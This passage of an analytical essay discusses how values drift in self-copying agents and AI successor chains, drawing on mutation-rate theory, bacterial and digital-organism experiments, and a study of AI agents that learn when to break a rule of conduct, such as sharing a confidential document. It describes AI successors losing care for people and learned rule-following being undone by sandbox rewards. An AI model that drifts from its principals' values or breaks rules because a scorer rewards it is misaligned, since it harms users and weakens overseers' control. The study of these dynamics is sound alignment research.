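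Omohundro allows for exceptions. If storing a complicated goal takes a lot of memory, an agent might delete parts it never expects to use. It might also give itself a desire to retaliate whatever the consequences and reveal that desire to potential attackers. The desire deters them only if it is real, so it may still shape the agent's behaviour after the threat has gone. In that case, the agent deliberately changes its values because of competition.

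Omohundro's argument is about what an agent would choose, while the reduction principle is about which agents become common. An agent may protect any goal, even a useless love of poetry, but Omohundro's argument doesn't establish that agents who protect such goals will outlast agents who don't.

A deliberate agent can also correct errors that selection can't. As Omohundro notes, evolution and markets act only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving agent can look for every weakness it might have. It can correct an error that affects one copy in a billion, even in a population of only a hundred agents, where the drift barrier would leave selection too weak to do so. But it has to notice the error and consider the correction worth the resources.

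### Long chains of successors

Suppose an AI system designs a successor, which designs another, and so on, with a 1% risk at each step of losing a value that is passed on only by copying. The value has a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. If successors can also learn the value from their environment, so that one without it has a 5% chance per step of regaining it, the chance that a successor has the value settles at five in six. Small copying errors can therefore almost eliminate a value that is only copied, while one that can also be learned stays common indefinitely.

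According to one argument about AI systems, after enough successors, the only motives left will be those that the environment keeps rewarding. A system may begin with many motives, including building tools, seeking power and caring about people. Tools and power help with almost any project, so successors that lack the motives to build tools or seek power tend to acquire them again. Nothing outside the system restores its care for people in the same way, and each successor may understand that care a little differently.

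The process can occur without competition, in a single chain of successors, but it requires the losses to be independent of what the agents want. A system that foresaw the loss could stop redesigning itself or spend longer on vetting. But it might also look back on the changes as moral progress, much as people today regard the rejection of slavery. An agent writing a specification for its successor might also accidentally leave out things it cares about, just as people who write down their moral principles often forget to mention fun.

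A drifting lineage may happen upon values that include guarding against drift. The guard then preserves whatever values the lineage has at that point, which may have little to do with the founder's. Some people conclude, more reassuringly, that drift will eventually stop this way. Suppose that an unguarded agent's successor acquires a guard with probability 1% per step and a guarded agent's successor loses it with probability 0.1%. In the long run, the lineage is guarded about 91% of the time. If guarded agents copy themselves more slowly, however, unguarded rivals may still outnumber them.

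### Genes and designers

The reduction principle applies most directly to agents that copy themselves as files, because the file carries both the agent's values and its method of copying, as an asexual genome does. But computers already copy files with very few errors, so selection can do little to make copying more faithful. Most of the risk to values comes from redesign, where the comparison with genes is weaker.

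A designer's checks are unlikely to reduce every kind of error equally. They may catch a successor that openly rejects its maker's goals but miss one that interprets those goals slightly differently. *Implications of the Reduction Principle for Cosmological Natural Selection* leaves open a related case, in which inheritance laws differ in the size of the changes they produce. A check that removed large errors and let small ones through could still be an advantage, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

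Designers' errors also tend to affect many agents at once. A company that runs a million copies of one flawed design has made a single mistake, so the population size that matters for the drift barrier is closer to the number of independent designs than to the number of running copies. With 50 independent designs, selection would have little effect on differences smaller than about 2%, so chance would probably outweigh the modifier's 1% advantage. There may also be too few generations for a small advantage to matter. The 1% advantage that multiplied the careful agents' relative numbers 160-fold over 500 generations would raise them by only 11% over ten redesigns.

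Successors can also lose the habit of careful copying. In the genetic model, the modifier is always inherited intact, but a designer checks its successors because it cares about something, and a successor may not care. Suppose careful agents lose their values 1% of the time instead of 2%, but another 2% of their successors lose the habit of checking. Careful agents with the helpful value then multiply by 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.970, compared with 0.98 for careless ones, so the habit dies out.

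Designers have an advantage over genes because they can keep records. They can compare each successor with a written account of the founder's values, or with a stored copy of the founder, instead of only with its immediate maker. Small changes are then less likely to accumulate unnoticed over many steps. The record protects the founder's values only as long as each successor still wants to consult it and interprets it in the same way.

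The assumption that the population is already near equilibrium is the hardest to carry over to agents that redesign their successors. An agent usually does this because it expects to improve on its present design, either because that design was never the best or because conditions have changed. In both cases some changes will be improvements, so the rule that selection favours the fewest changes may no longer hold.

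## Why changing conditions favour copying errors

Suppose conditions favour agents that hoard for 100 generations, then agents that spend freely for the next 100, and keep alternating. Agents with the wrong value die out, or nearly so. A lineage of hoarders that copies its value perfectly flourishes until the first change and then disappears. If it sometimes makes copying errors, it always includes a few spenders and so survives the change, but until then it loses some members in every generation because the errors give them the wrong value. Under these conditions, selection favours some copying error, and the amount depends mainly on how long each period lasts.

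### The 1/T rule

To come through one spell, a line of descent has to switch values once, when conditions change, and then copy faithfully T times. If each copy switches with probability m, the chance of doing both is

m(1 − m)^T.

The derivative of its logarithm is 1/m − T/(1 − m), and setting that to zero gives

m = 1/(T + 1).

For T = 99, the best error rate is 1%, and 0.37% of lines survive each spell. With an error rate of 0.1%, only 0.09% survive, because too few switch in time. With a rate of 10%, only 0.0003% survive, because almost none stay switched. Halving the best rate reduces survival only to 0.30%, and doubling it only to 0.27%. But these differences compound, so after ten spells a lineage with a 1% error rate outnumbers one with a 0.5% rate about sevenfold.

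The best error rate stays the same even if only one error in twenty produces the value that the new conditions favour, because the chance of success is then a twentieth as large at every error rate. The best rate is higher if the lineage needs several changes at once. For k changes, the expression becomes m^k(1 − m)^T and the best rate is k/(T + k), or about 2.9% for three changes.

In *Optimal Mutation Rates in Dynamic Environments*, Nilsson and Snoad derive a general formula for the best error rate for genomes, k/(στ). Here τ is the time between changes and σ is how fast the best type copies itself, so στ is roughly the number of rounds of copying between changes. In their simulations, the population generally converged on the strain whose error rate was closest to the predicted rate. When error rates could themselves mutate, populations spent more time above the best rate than below it,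 because the most faithful strains were liable to have no member of the newly favoured type when conditions changed.

The error rate that is best for a population need not spread within it. Nilsson and Snoad credit the geneticist Motoo Kimura with an early form of the rule, but point out that it minimises harm to the population as a whole, which leaves open whether careful copiers could displace careless ones from within. In *Evolutionarily Stable Mutation Rate in a Periodically Changing Environment* (1989), Ishii, Matsuda and colleagues looked for a stable error rate, one that no rival could displace. If copies always inherit the error rate together with the trait it affects, the stable rate is also best for long-term growth. Carja, Liberman and Feldman recount in *The Evolution of Phenotypic Switching in Subdivided Populations* (2014) that this rate is 1/n when selection favours each type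 in turn for n generations. Ishii and colleagues also found that when several cycles overlap, the slowest has the most influence on the stable rate, and that the rate is higher if accurate copying takes resources.

A lineage's long-term growth is the product of its growth in each spell, so one terrible spell can cancel many good ones. A lineage that triples in each of nine spells and shrinks to a thousandth in the tenth ends up about 20 times its original size, while one that doubles nine times and then halves ends up 256 times its original size. *Evolution under Stochastic Transmission* (2025) describes how errors can raise the geometric mean of fitness across changing conditions even where they would lower fitness in constant ones.

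### When perfect copying still wins

The rule assumes that holding the wrong value is ruinous and that holders of either value do equally badly when it is out of favour. The table below relaxes both assumptions. Each value is in favour for 100 generations at a time, when its holders leave one copy each. When it is out of favour, they leave fewer. Errors turn hoarders into spenders as often as the reverse. The last column compares growth over a full cycle of 200 generations at the best error rate with growth under perfect copying.

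| Loss per generation when out of favour (hoarders / spenders) | Best error rate | Growth relative to perfect copying |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1.0% | about 10^26 times |
| 1% / 1% | about 1.5% | 1.07 times |
| 10% / 50% | about 1.1% | about 70 times |
| 1% / 50% | zero | the same |

When both values lose only 1% per generation, copying errors still help, but only by about 0.03% per generation. Chance would usually outweigh this gain in a population of fewer than about 3,000 agents. When hoarders barely suffer in bad times and spenders suffer badly, the best plan is to always hoard and copy perfectly. A lineage that does this keeps 37% of its numbers over a full cycle, compared with about 9% if it has a 1% error rate.

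In the third row, a hoarding lineage gains from errors only if some descendants switch to spending and later switch back. That takes two errors, so when the error rate m is very small, the gain is proportional to m², while the loss from hoarders who switch at the wrong time is proportional to m. Selection therefore pushes any error rate below about 0.002% down to zero, although a rate of 1.1% would do about 70 times better. *On the relationship between mutation rates and growth rates* reports the same pattern in its model of a changing environment. Growth is highest at some nonzero error rate, but zero is always a local maximum, which suggests that a population that starts with few errors will evolve to make none. Agents that copy themselves as computer files would start with few errors.

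*Evolution in changing environments* (2014) extends the theory to random changes and unequal selection. It treats the length, shape and randomness of environmental cycles as separate influences on the stable rate. In the two-value model, a rate near 1/T resists invasion if changes keep recurring and badly hurt the holders of both values. If one value does tolerably well in all conditions, a rate of zero resists invasion.

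### Hitchhiking

Error rates can also rise without any cycle, through what biologists call hitchhiking. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 makes copying errors at 100 times the rate of the rest. These error-prone agents then make about 1% of the population's errors, including about 1% of the few that help. When a helpful error arises in one of them, its descendants inherit both the helpful change and the high error rate. If those descendants take over the population, the high error rate spreads with them.

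A careful agent usually makes the helpful change first. But if careless agents return to one in 10,000 before each new improvement, they have about a 39% chance of winning at least one of 50 takeovers. Populations that start identical can therefore end up with very different error rates.

Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Maddamsetti and Grant (2020), in *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, report that six of the twelve evolved much higher rates of point mutation (changes to single letters of DNA), although all twelve lived in the same conditions for more than 73,000 generations. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports an increase of about a hundredfold. Defects in DNA repair caused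 the increase, and Maddamsetti and Grant think these defects probably spread by hitchhiking with highly beneficial mutations, not because they were useful themselves.

The rate of new point mutations later fell clearly in three of the six populations. In one of these, the original defect was an extra copy of a short repeated stretch of DNA in a repair gene, which appeared within 2,250 generations. Around generation 42,250, a mutation that restored the normal number of repeats took over the population, and error rates returned to roughly their ancestral level. In a fourth population, a defect in one repair gene had appeared by generation 26,250. Changes in a second gene later partly made up for it, but the mutation rate fell only slightly. Theory predicts such falls in a population that has already made most of the easy improvements, because the harm from errors then outweighs the benefit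 of the few that help.

A shorter experiment links mutation rates to the environment more directly. In *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress*, *E. coli* evolved to tolerate ethanol, and high mutation rates accompanied high tolerance. While the researchers held the ethanol concentration constant, mutation rates fell quickly. The researchers found no reversal of the defects that had raised the rates, so other mutations had probably compensated for them.

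Hitchhiking is one possible explanation for high error rates under stress. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* mentions another, that stress may shrink the population until selection can no longer keep errors rare. High error rates don't guarantee fast improvement. In *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) engineered bacteria with mutation rates up to 100 times the normal one, let them evolve for 3,000 generations, and found that high rates limited adaptation.

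For agents with values, the changes that spread alongside a beneficial mutation may matter more than the beneficial mutation itself. Maddamsetti and Grant note that in the error-prone populations, a few beneficial mutations carried along large numbers of nearly neutral ones. In one population, more than 100 mutations took over together at around generation 45,000. If a careless agent stumbled on a better way to allocate its machines and its descendants took over, their other values would spread too, including any that earlier careless copying had altered. The whole population could lose a fondness for poetry this way, even if that fondness had never harmed anyone.

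Hitchhiking works only while the helpful change and the careless copying stay together. Sexual reproduction separates them, and *Elevated mutation rates are unlikely to evolve in sexual species* (Romero-Mujalli, Jeltsch and Tiedemann, 2019) reaches the conclusion in its title even for rapid environmental change. Similarly, agents that could adopt a rival's improvement without its copying methods might all gain from a careless agent's discovery and still keep copying carefully.

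### Digital organisms that copied too faithfully

Selection does not always find the error rate that a lineage needs, though the 1/T rule might suggest that it does. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, tested this with self-copying computer programs, which ran faster if they evolved the ability to perform logical operations. They first held the error rate fixed at each of 15 levels for about 15,000 generations. Programs of 100 instructions ended up fittest with about 4.6 errors per copy. They then let the error rate itself evolve. It ended far below the best level, whether it had started above or below that level, and the populations finished billions of times less fit than those held at 4.6.

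In populations that started with too many copying errors, the error rate fell past the best long-term rate and kept falling. To find out why, Clune and colleagues set programs that differed only in their error rates against each other. Programs that copied perfectly drove those with the best long-term rate to extinction in all 50 runs, each time within 40 generations. The perfect copiers won because they produced fewer damaged offspring, and the others died out before their errors had produced anything useful.

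Clune and colleagues suspected that the problem came from changes that help only in combination. For example, a willingness to lend and a determination to be repaid might together do better than hoarding, while willingness to lend alone ruins the lender. Biologists describe this as two peaks of fitness with a valley between them. In a simplified version of the experiment, the researchers alternated conditions every 300 generations and varied the width of the valley. With no valley or a narrow one, the error rate evolved close to the best value. As the valley widened, the best rate rose, but the rate that evolved fell until it was orders of magnitude too low.

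The failure happens because a lineage has to wait for a successful crossing. In one set of contests, with a valley three steps wide, half the programs had the best rate of 0.24 errors per copy and half had a quarter of that. The best-rate lineage took over in 149 of 250 contests and the lower-rate lineage in 24, with the rest unfinished after 300 generations. When the researchers gave the best-rate lineage one member already on the far side, it won 242 times and the lower-rate lineage never did. The best rate therefore rarely loses to a lower one in any single period between changes, but each change in conditions starts another wait. Each drop in the error rate also makes the next wait longer, which gives even lower rates a better chance.

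The result held across many variations, including different ancestors, periodic changes in which operations earned a reward, and different ways for error rates to mutate. But the populations had only 3,600 members, and Clune and colleagues leave open how much population size matters.

### The best rate and the evolved rate

The error rate that selection produces can differ from the rate that would serve a lineage best. The two rates are the same in the model that Ishii and colleagues analysed, because a useful change there takes only one error and the population is infinite, so some member has always made that error already. The rates differ when useful changes take a long time to appear, because selection acts immediately on the harm from errors but can act on the benefit only after a useful change has appeared.

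Error rates can also evolve to be too high. Clune and colleagues discuss a theoretical prediction that hitchhiking could keep raising error rates in asexual populations, as each helpful mutation spreads a lineage that makes even more errors, until the population accumulates so much damage that it dies out. They think this requires a fitness landscape without valleys. So a lineage may make too few copying errors where improvements are hard to reach and too many where they are easy to reach, and the mismatch lasts until a rival or a disaster ends it.

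The best error rate also depends on how far ahead one looks. In the first digital experiment, the lowest error rate gave the highest fitness for the first 50 generations, and a rate of 4.6 errors per copy became the best only from about generation 230. A designer that could foresee changes in conditions might do better than selection over any time span. It could copy its values faithfully to most of its successors and give a few of them different values as insurance. It could also plan a combination of changes to its successors without waiting for copying errors to produce it.

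In all these calculations, a lineage succeeds if it survives, whatever it has come to value. The founder hoards, but a hundred generations later its descendants spend. If conditions alternate, hoarding returns after the next change, but if each change favours something new, it never returns. An agent that values hoarding for its own sake, and not merely having descendants, would gain nothing from copying errors that insure its lineage against change.

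### Which changes matter for values

A single change raises error rates only temporarily. Lenski's bacteria lived in constant conditions that were new to them at first, and four of the six error-prone populations had acquired a repair defect by generation 7,250. *Variable Mutation Rates as an Adaptive Strategy in Replicator Populations* explains that a population far from its best possible state has more to gain from errors than one near it, because more improvements are within reach. In the simulations in *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms*, a related trait, robustness to mutation, fell after an abrupt change and then returned to the level that suits constant conditions.

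This gives the frontier conjecture some support. In the essay, careful copying lost because it took time, but here it loses even when it takes no time, because a population new to its surroundings can benefit from altered copies. One of Lenski's populations crossed something like a frontier when it evolved the ability to feed on citrate at around generation 30,000, and a repair defect had appeared in it by generation 34,750. But the timing alone doesn't show that the new food favoured errors, and five other populations acquired such defects without evolving that ability.

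Fidelity would stay low only if new frontiers kept appearing. If a lineage had to change its values once every 100 generations, selection would favour an error rate of only 1% under the rule, which most people would call high fidelity. If it had to change them every generation or two, selection would favour a much higher rate. *An equilibrium for phenotypic variance in fluctuating environments owing to epigenetics* found a similar difference in simulations where one variant of a gene made offspring more variable. The variant's share of the population hovered around a half when conditions changed rapidly and around a fifth when a cycle of change took more than 50 generations.

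If conditions change only once every 10,000 generations, the best error rate is 0.01%, and a population of 1,000 would produce a switched copy about once in ten generations. If agents with the wrong value die quickly, there may well be none with the right value when conditions change. Rare changes may therefore wipe out faithful lineages, but they don't prevent faithful copying from evolving in between.

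Copying errors can become more useful when the same changes in conditions keep recurring. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, digital organisms evolved genomes in which a mutation was more likely to produce a form suited to different conditions. This worked best when conditions switched between two familiar states about every 30 generations. Agents in such a world might evolve values that switch easily between two settings but are otherwise stable. On a qualitatively new frontier, agents would have no past exposure to the conditions that could shape their errors in this way, so more of those errors would be useless.

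Whether a change affects everyone also matters, because a faithful lineage can survive a local change elsewhere and return when conditions suit it again. *Evolution under Stochastic Transmission* notes that fluctuating conditions can favour migration between places for the same reason they favour errors. Permanent differences between places don't have this effect, because the reduction principle applies to migration too.

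Abundance plays little part in any of this, and some evidence suggests that the conjecture is wrong to associate low copying fidelity with room to expand. According to *Growth rate-dependent mutations and phenotypic switching facilitate rapid adaptation*, *E. coli* often has higher mutation rates when it grows slowly, for example after exposure to antibiotics, and lower ones once a beneficial mutation lets it grow fast again. Biologists disagree about whether this is an adaptation or a by-product of how cells respond to stress, but in either case the bacteria copy less faithfully when conditions are harsh.

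All these results assume that an agent can respond to new conditions only by having altered offspring. *The Inheritance of Phenotypes* (Lachmann and Jablonka, 1996) finds that inheriting a response helps when conditions last longer than a generation and a fresh response would come too late. An agent that can quickly work out what a new situation calls for may not need different values to cope with it.

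## Fixed values with learned behaviour

Suppose the agents in a lineage want full granaries, and the climate shifts so that grain grows on the hills instead of in the valley. An agent that can try both places and compare the harvests will move uphill without any copying error or change in what it wants. A lineage that learns like this can keep its values through many changes in conditions, as long as learning does better than inherited habit.

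### When learning pays

Change doesn't always favour learning. If the valley is always the better place to sow, an agent that inherits the habit of sowing there loses no harvests to experiments. If the better place changes at random every season, last season's harvest doesn't help predict where to sow this season. In a 1991 model, the behavioural ecologist David Stephens separated change between generations from change within a lifetime. Learning is favoured when parents and offspring face different conditions, but conditions stay steady enough within a lifetime for past experience to be useful.

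A simple version needs two probabilities. Let F be the share of generations in which the valley is better, where F is at least a half, and let R be the probability that an agent's first harvest points to the better place. An agent whose first harvest points to the hills should move only if

(1 − F)R > F(1 − R),

which simplifies to R > F. If the valley is better in 90% of generations and experience is right 70% of the time, agents that ignore their experience choose correctly more often than agents that follow it. If the valley is better in only half of generations, those that follow it are right 70% of the time and those with a fixed habit 50%. Any time or resources that learning takes up raise the value of R at which it pays.

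Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested these ideas with fruit flies. They varied how often the same action was best from generation to generation and how reliably a fly's own experience pointed to the best action. Aimee Dunlap reports in her dissertation, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), that after 30 generations the two variables together determined whether learning or non-learning evolved.

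Animals learn some associations more easily than others. Rats, for example, readily link a taste with sickness and a sight or sound with an electric shock, as *Origins of Knowledge* recounts. In the next experiment, reported in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) paired bitter quinine with colours or odours and varied how reliable each kind of cue was. According to Dunlap-Lehtilä, after 40 generations the flies that had evolved with reliable odours learned better about odour than about colour, and those with reliable colours did the reverse.

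Even agents that learn their behaviour inherit a bias about which evidence to use. At a qualitatively new frontier, that bias may lead them to use the wrong cues, and they may learn slowly there even if they learned well in their original environment.

In another fly experiment, however, populations evolved better learning even though the same choice was always correct for them, perhaps because a fly born with a weak or mistaken preference could correct it through learning. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, also warn that "change" means very different things in different models.

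### Goals that stand in for success

A learner needs some way to tell good results from bad ones. Animals want food, warmth and company, although selection could in principle have produced animals that want only descendants and learn everything else. Economists have proposed several reasons why it didn't.

Arthur Robson's *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001) explains why animals have goals and not just a list of fixed responses. No list could cover every situation, but an animal that ranks outcomes and learns which actions lead to them can cope with combinations of circumstances that none of its ancestors met.

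In *Information, Evolution and Utility* (2006), Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels explain that those goals include more than reproduction because an individual understands too little about how its actions affect its number of descendants. Suppose one food raises the average number of surviving offspring from 2.0 to 2.1, and the number varies by luck about as much as if births were random events. Someone would have to compare roughly 1,600 lives on each diet to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. No animal can do that, but selection acts on many thousands of lives and can favour animals that simply like the better food.

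In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), Luis Rayo and Gary Becker treat happiness as a measuring instrument that has a limited range and can't register small differences. Such an instrument works best if it measures success against a moving standard, such as one's own recent past or one's neighbours. A farmer whose harvest doubles is then happier for a while, but soon comes to see the larger harvest as normal. An agent built this way may keep raising its targets even though its underlying values haven't changed.

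In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selector" for an inner mechanism that rejects a bad action before natural selection can eliminate the agent. For example, an animal that finds a poisonous berry bitter can spit it out before the poison kills it.

A fixed preference for sweet over bitter food helps an animal survive as long as bitterness predicts poison. On an island where the bitter berries are nourishing and the sweet ones toxic, the animal will still look for sweet berries, and the better it learns, the more toxic berries it will find. Learning solves the problem of grain that moves uphill, because full granaries are still worth having, but it doesn't help when pursuing the goal no longer leads to survival, unless the animal can notice this and care about it.

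This bears on the frontier conjecture. On a frontier much like earlier ones, agents mostly need new ways to pursue the same goals, which they can learn with fixed values. Pursuing an inherited goal is more likely to stop leading to success when the frontier is qualitatively new, so altered values could again be an advantage there. This is less of a problem for patient agents that understand their situation, since they can first gather whatever helps them survive and pursue their inherited goal, such as building granaries, later.

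### Copies that share a risk

Experience also doesn't help when an agent must act before it can find out what conditions require. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study a lineage of AI agents in this position. Each copy either completes an assigned task or obeys a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. The environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20%. All copies in a generation face the same environment. Those that choose the rewarded action leave m copies each, and the others leave none.

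A single copy does best by always choosing the task, since it then succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, the first generation that rewards conduct wipes out the lineage. Suppose instead that a share p of the copies choose the task. The lineage multiplies by mp when the task pays and by m(1 − p) when conduct pays. Over many generations, its typical growth per generation is

m · p^0.8 · (1 − p)^0.2.

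The logarithm of this expression has the derivative 0.8/p − 0.2/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.8. The lineage therefore grows fastest when its copies split between the options in the same proportion as the rewards, which is called probability matching. Each copy then chooses correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, compared with 80% if it always chose the option that is rewarded more often.

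Biologists call this kind of insurance bet-hedging. The same mathematics underlies the Kelly criterion, a rule gamblers use to divide a stake among outcomes so that their wealth grows fastest. The table shows how different divisions perform when m is 2.

| Share of copies choosing the task | Typical growth per generation | Shortfall in log growth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.193 |
| 80% | 1.21 | 0 |
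| 90% | 1.16 | 0.044 |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.429 |
| 100% | extinct at the first conduct state | infinite |

The shortfall in the last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

0.8 ln(0.8/p) + 0.2 ln(0.2/(1 − p)).

A lineage that sends 90% of its copies to the task shrinks by only about 4% per generation relative to the matching lineage, but after 100 generations it is about 1/85 as large. Near the best division, doubling the error in the division roughly quadruples the loss per generation.

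The result depends on the copies sharing the risk. If each copy faced its own independent state, as it might when each serves a different customer, losses would average out and the lineage would grow fastest by always choosing the task. Brennan and colleagues calculate that the best share of task choices is 88% if the state is common to all copies half of the time, and 97% if it is common a tenth of the time. Always choosing the task is also best if the penalty is milder and copies that choose it in a conduct generation keep at least a fifth of the usual number of descendants.

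The calculation also assumes a huge population, in which the share of copies making each choice matches its probability exactly. In a lineage of ten copies that each choose the task with probability 0.8, all ten choose it 11% of the time, and the lineage then dies out if selection rewards conduct in that generation.

### Three ways to settle a conflict

The right division is easy to find when a designer knows how often rewards occur, but designers usually don't, and the frequencies differ between situations. For instance, when a user asks an assistant to share a confidential document, the urgency of the request and the sensitivity of the document can vary. Brennan and colleagues compare three policies for such conflicts.

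A task-only policy always completes the task. It grows faster than any other policy in a sandbox, which here means a training environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent finished. Among people who sometimes reward good conduct instead, it dies out in the first generation where they do so, which takes five generations on average in the 80/20 example.

A fixed linear policy multiplies the stakes of the task and of the rule by fixed weights and compares the results. If the task's stakes have any weight, a large enough payoff will almost always outweigh the rule, even where people never reward breaking it. For example, the assistant will share the document once the request is urgent enough. Giving the task's stakes no weight prevents this, but the agent then completes tasks at most half the time, even where people nearly always want it to.

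A learned policy keeps a count for each situation. If the situation has come up n times and the task paid in k of them, the agent chooses the task with probability

(1 + k)/(2 + n),

assuming that it began with no leaning either way. The probability approaches the true frequency as experience accumulates. The stakes don't appear in the formula, so a bigger payoff can't sway the agent unless it changes which action people reward.

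The paper's numerical example has 144 equally likely situations, and humans never reward the task in 60 of them. Even with the best possible weights, the linear policy falls short of ideal log growth by 0.074 per generation. After 100 generations, its lineage is about 1/1,600 as large as a perfectly adapted one. The learned policy starts out worse but overtakes the linear one after about 1,260 generations, or roughly nine encounters with each situation. After 20,000 generations, its shortfall is 0.005. Brennan and colleagues caution that their linear policy is a narrow class and that other ways of reducing two objectives to one score need not share its faults.

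### Undoing what an agent has learned

The authors use "socialization" for learning from what humans reward. The same openness to experience lets a different environment undo it. Suppose an agent has met a situation h times among humans, who never rewarded the task there, and then meets it n times in a sandbox that always does. Its probability of breaking the rule is now

(1 + n)/(2 + h + n),

which reaches one half when n equals h. A disposition that took 1,000 lessons to form takes 1,000 contrary lessons to reverse.

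Individual violations begin much sooner. The probability of a violation rises slightly with each sandbox exposure, and the risk accumulates over successive decisions. If an evaluator watches one decision at each exposure, a first violation becomes more likely than not after 12 exposures for an agent with 100 human lessons, and after 37 for an agent with 1,000. This number of exposures grows only with the square root of the number of human lessons. If 100 copies act at once, it falls to roughly a tenth.

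An agent that forgets has far less protection. If each new experience moves its probability a tenth of the way towards whichever action was just rewarded, seven sandbox exposures are enough to reverse its disposition, however long its human training lasted.

Forgetting can still be useful, because an agent that gives all its past experience equal weight is slow to respond when people's judgements change. Brennan and colleagues cite earlier work by Lo and Zhang in which selection favoured finite memory in changing environments. So the conditions that make copying errors useful can also favour agents whose learned behaviour is easy to change, even if those agents copy themselves perfectly.

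### When a prohibition does better

An agent that learns to follow a rule never entirely stops breaking it. In a situation that comes up 139 times, and where humans never reward the task, an agent with no initial leaning breaks the rule 4.5 times on average. Giving the agent a strong initial leaning towards good conduct, equivalent to 10,000 imaginary lessons, lowers the average to 0.014. Alternatively, the designer can make the rule-breaking action unavailable, so that no later experience can restore it.

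Brennan and colleagues work out what happens to a deployment of 100 copies over those 139 encounters. In the middle column of the table below, the rule is correct, and a regulator or operator shuts down the whole deployment if any copy violates it once. In the last column, the rule is mistaken because humans reward the task 5% of the time, and the deployment ends if no copy chooses the task on such an occasion.

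| Design | Survival if the rule is correct | Survival if the rule is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| No initial leaning | under 0.01% | 92% |
| Strong initial leaning | 25% | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 100% | 0.1% |

A prohibition therefore works better when the designer is sure of the rule, especially if a single violation eliminates every copy. A strong leaning toward the rule is a poor compromise in this example, because it fails three-quarters of the time when the rule is right and almost always when the rule is wrong. A leaning looks better when violations eliminate only the copies that commit them.

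The dilemma is also less severe if refusing a rewarded task is not fatal. Suppose a copy that refuses leaves half as many descendants as one that complies, while a copy that breaks the rule leaves none. A lineage then grows fastest by always refusing the task unless it is rewarded more than half of the time. A learner can follow that policy exactly. After 100 human lessons, it commits no violations in 100 sandbox exposures, and it can still change its behaviour if the evidence is strong enough.

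### Small neural networks

Counting rules are simpler than the neural networks in real AI systems, so Brennan and colleagues also trained small networks on the same 144 situations. Each network took a situation's stakes and gave a probability of choosing the task. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward, while others learned by REINFORCE, a standard method that makes a network more likely to repeat its own rewarded actions. Within each group, some trained only on their latest experience and others kept replaying their whole history.

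Of these networks, only the one that predicted rewards and replayed its history came close to human trade-offs. After 20,000 generations its shortfall was 0.0011, smaller than the counting rule's 0.0048. The predictor without replay had a shortfall of 0.13 and stopped improving. The REINFORCE networks did far worse, with shortfalls of 1.1 with replay and 1.3 without, because they moved towards always taking whichever action was rewarded more often. Although this is the best strategy for a single copy, it is ruinous for a lineage whose copies share the same risks.

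The networks then moved to a sandbox. After about 21 exposures per situation, the predictor with replay broke the rule 12% of the time where humans had never rewarded the task. The predictor without replay broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four exposures. Replay also preserved bad behaviour. When the sandbox came first, the predictor with replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 generations among humans, while the predictor without replay fell below that level within about 30 generations.

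When the task's stakes were twice the highest level in training, the two predictors broke the rule in 8% and 9% of cases. A forgetful predictor with an extra input marking the situations where humans never reward the task broke the rule in 43%.

These results are averages over five runs of small networks with two actions. Brennan and colleagues do not claim that language models work the same way, and they propose an experiment to test whether they do. Their model leaves out agents that ask for clarification and agents that deceive or manipulate whoever hands out the rewards. It also takes the rewards as given. Agents learn to match what the environment rewards, which may not be what people ought to want, and a badly designed environment will shape them as effectively as a good one.

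### Whether these policies are stable values

The 80/20 lineage can divide its copies in two ways that produce identical growth. In one, every copy inherits the same rule of choosing the task with probability 0.8. The copies' choices therefore tend to bring about the same mixture as their parent's. The value is inherited with perfect fidelity and remains stable, even though individual copies behave differently.

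In the other, each copy is devoted either to the task or to good conduct, and 80% of every agent's offspring are task agents, whichever kind the parent is. Only one kind of agent survives each generation, so the survivors must produce both kinds. If task agents had only task agents as offspring, the lineage would die at the next conduct generation. A task agent therefore passes its value to 80% of its copies, and a conduct agent to only 20%. The survivors are task agents in 80% of generations, so average fidelity is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%.

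Copies of an agent can behave differently because their values drift or because they share a rule that includes chance. Selection acts only on what the copies do, so a need for varied behaviour does not favour one arrangement over the other. An agent that cares about its values would have good reason to prefer the shared rule.

Learned policies are harder to classify. A fly that learns which odour goes with quinine changes its beliefs but still dislikes bitterness as much as before. The assistant's case depends on how it interprets its counts. If it wants to serve its users and treats past rewards as evidence of what they want, then learning from those rewards doesn't change its values. Such an assistant would pay little attention to a sandbox scorer once it learned that the scores didn't reflect what its users wanted.

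The counting rule treats a reward from a scorer exactly like a reward from a person, unless the agent recognises the sandbox as a different situation and keeps a separate count for it. Without a separate count, enough exposure to the sandbox changes what the agent's choices tend to bring about. This is value drift under the definition used here, even though the learning rule has not changed. One could say that the agent has always valued doing whatever its surroundings reward. That value is very stable, but almost any conduct satisfies it, much as almost any successor satisfied the easygoing lineage.

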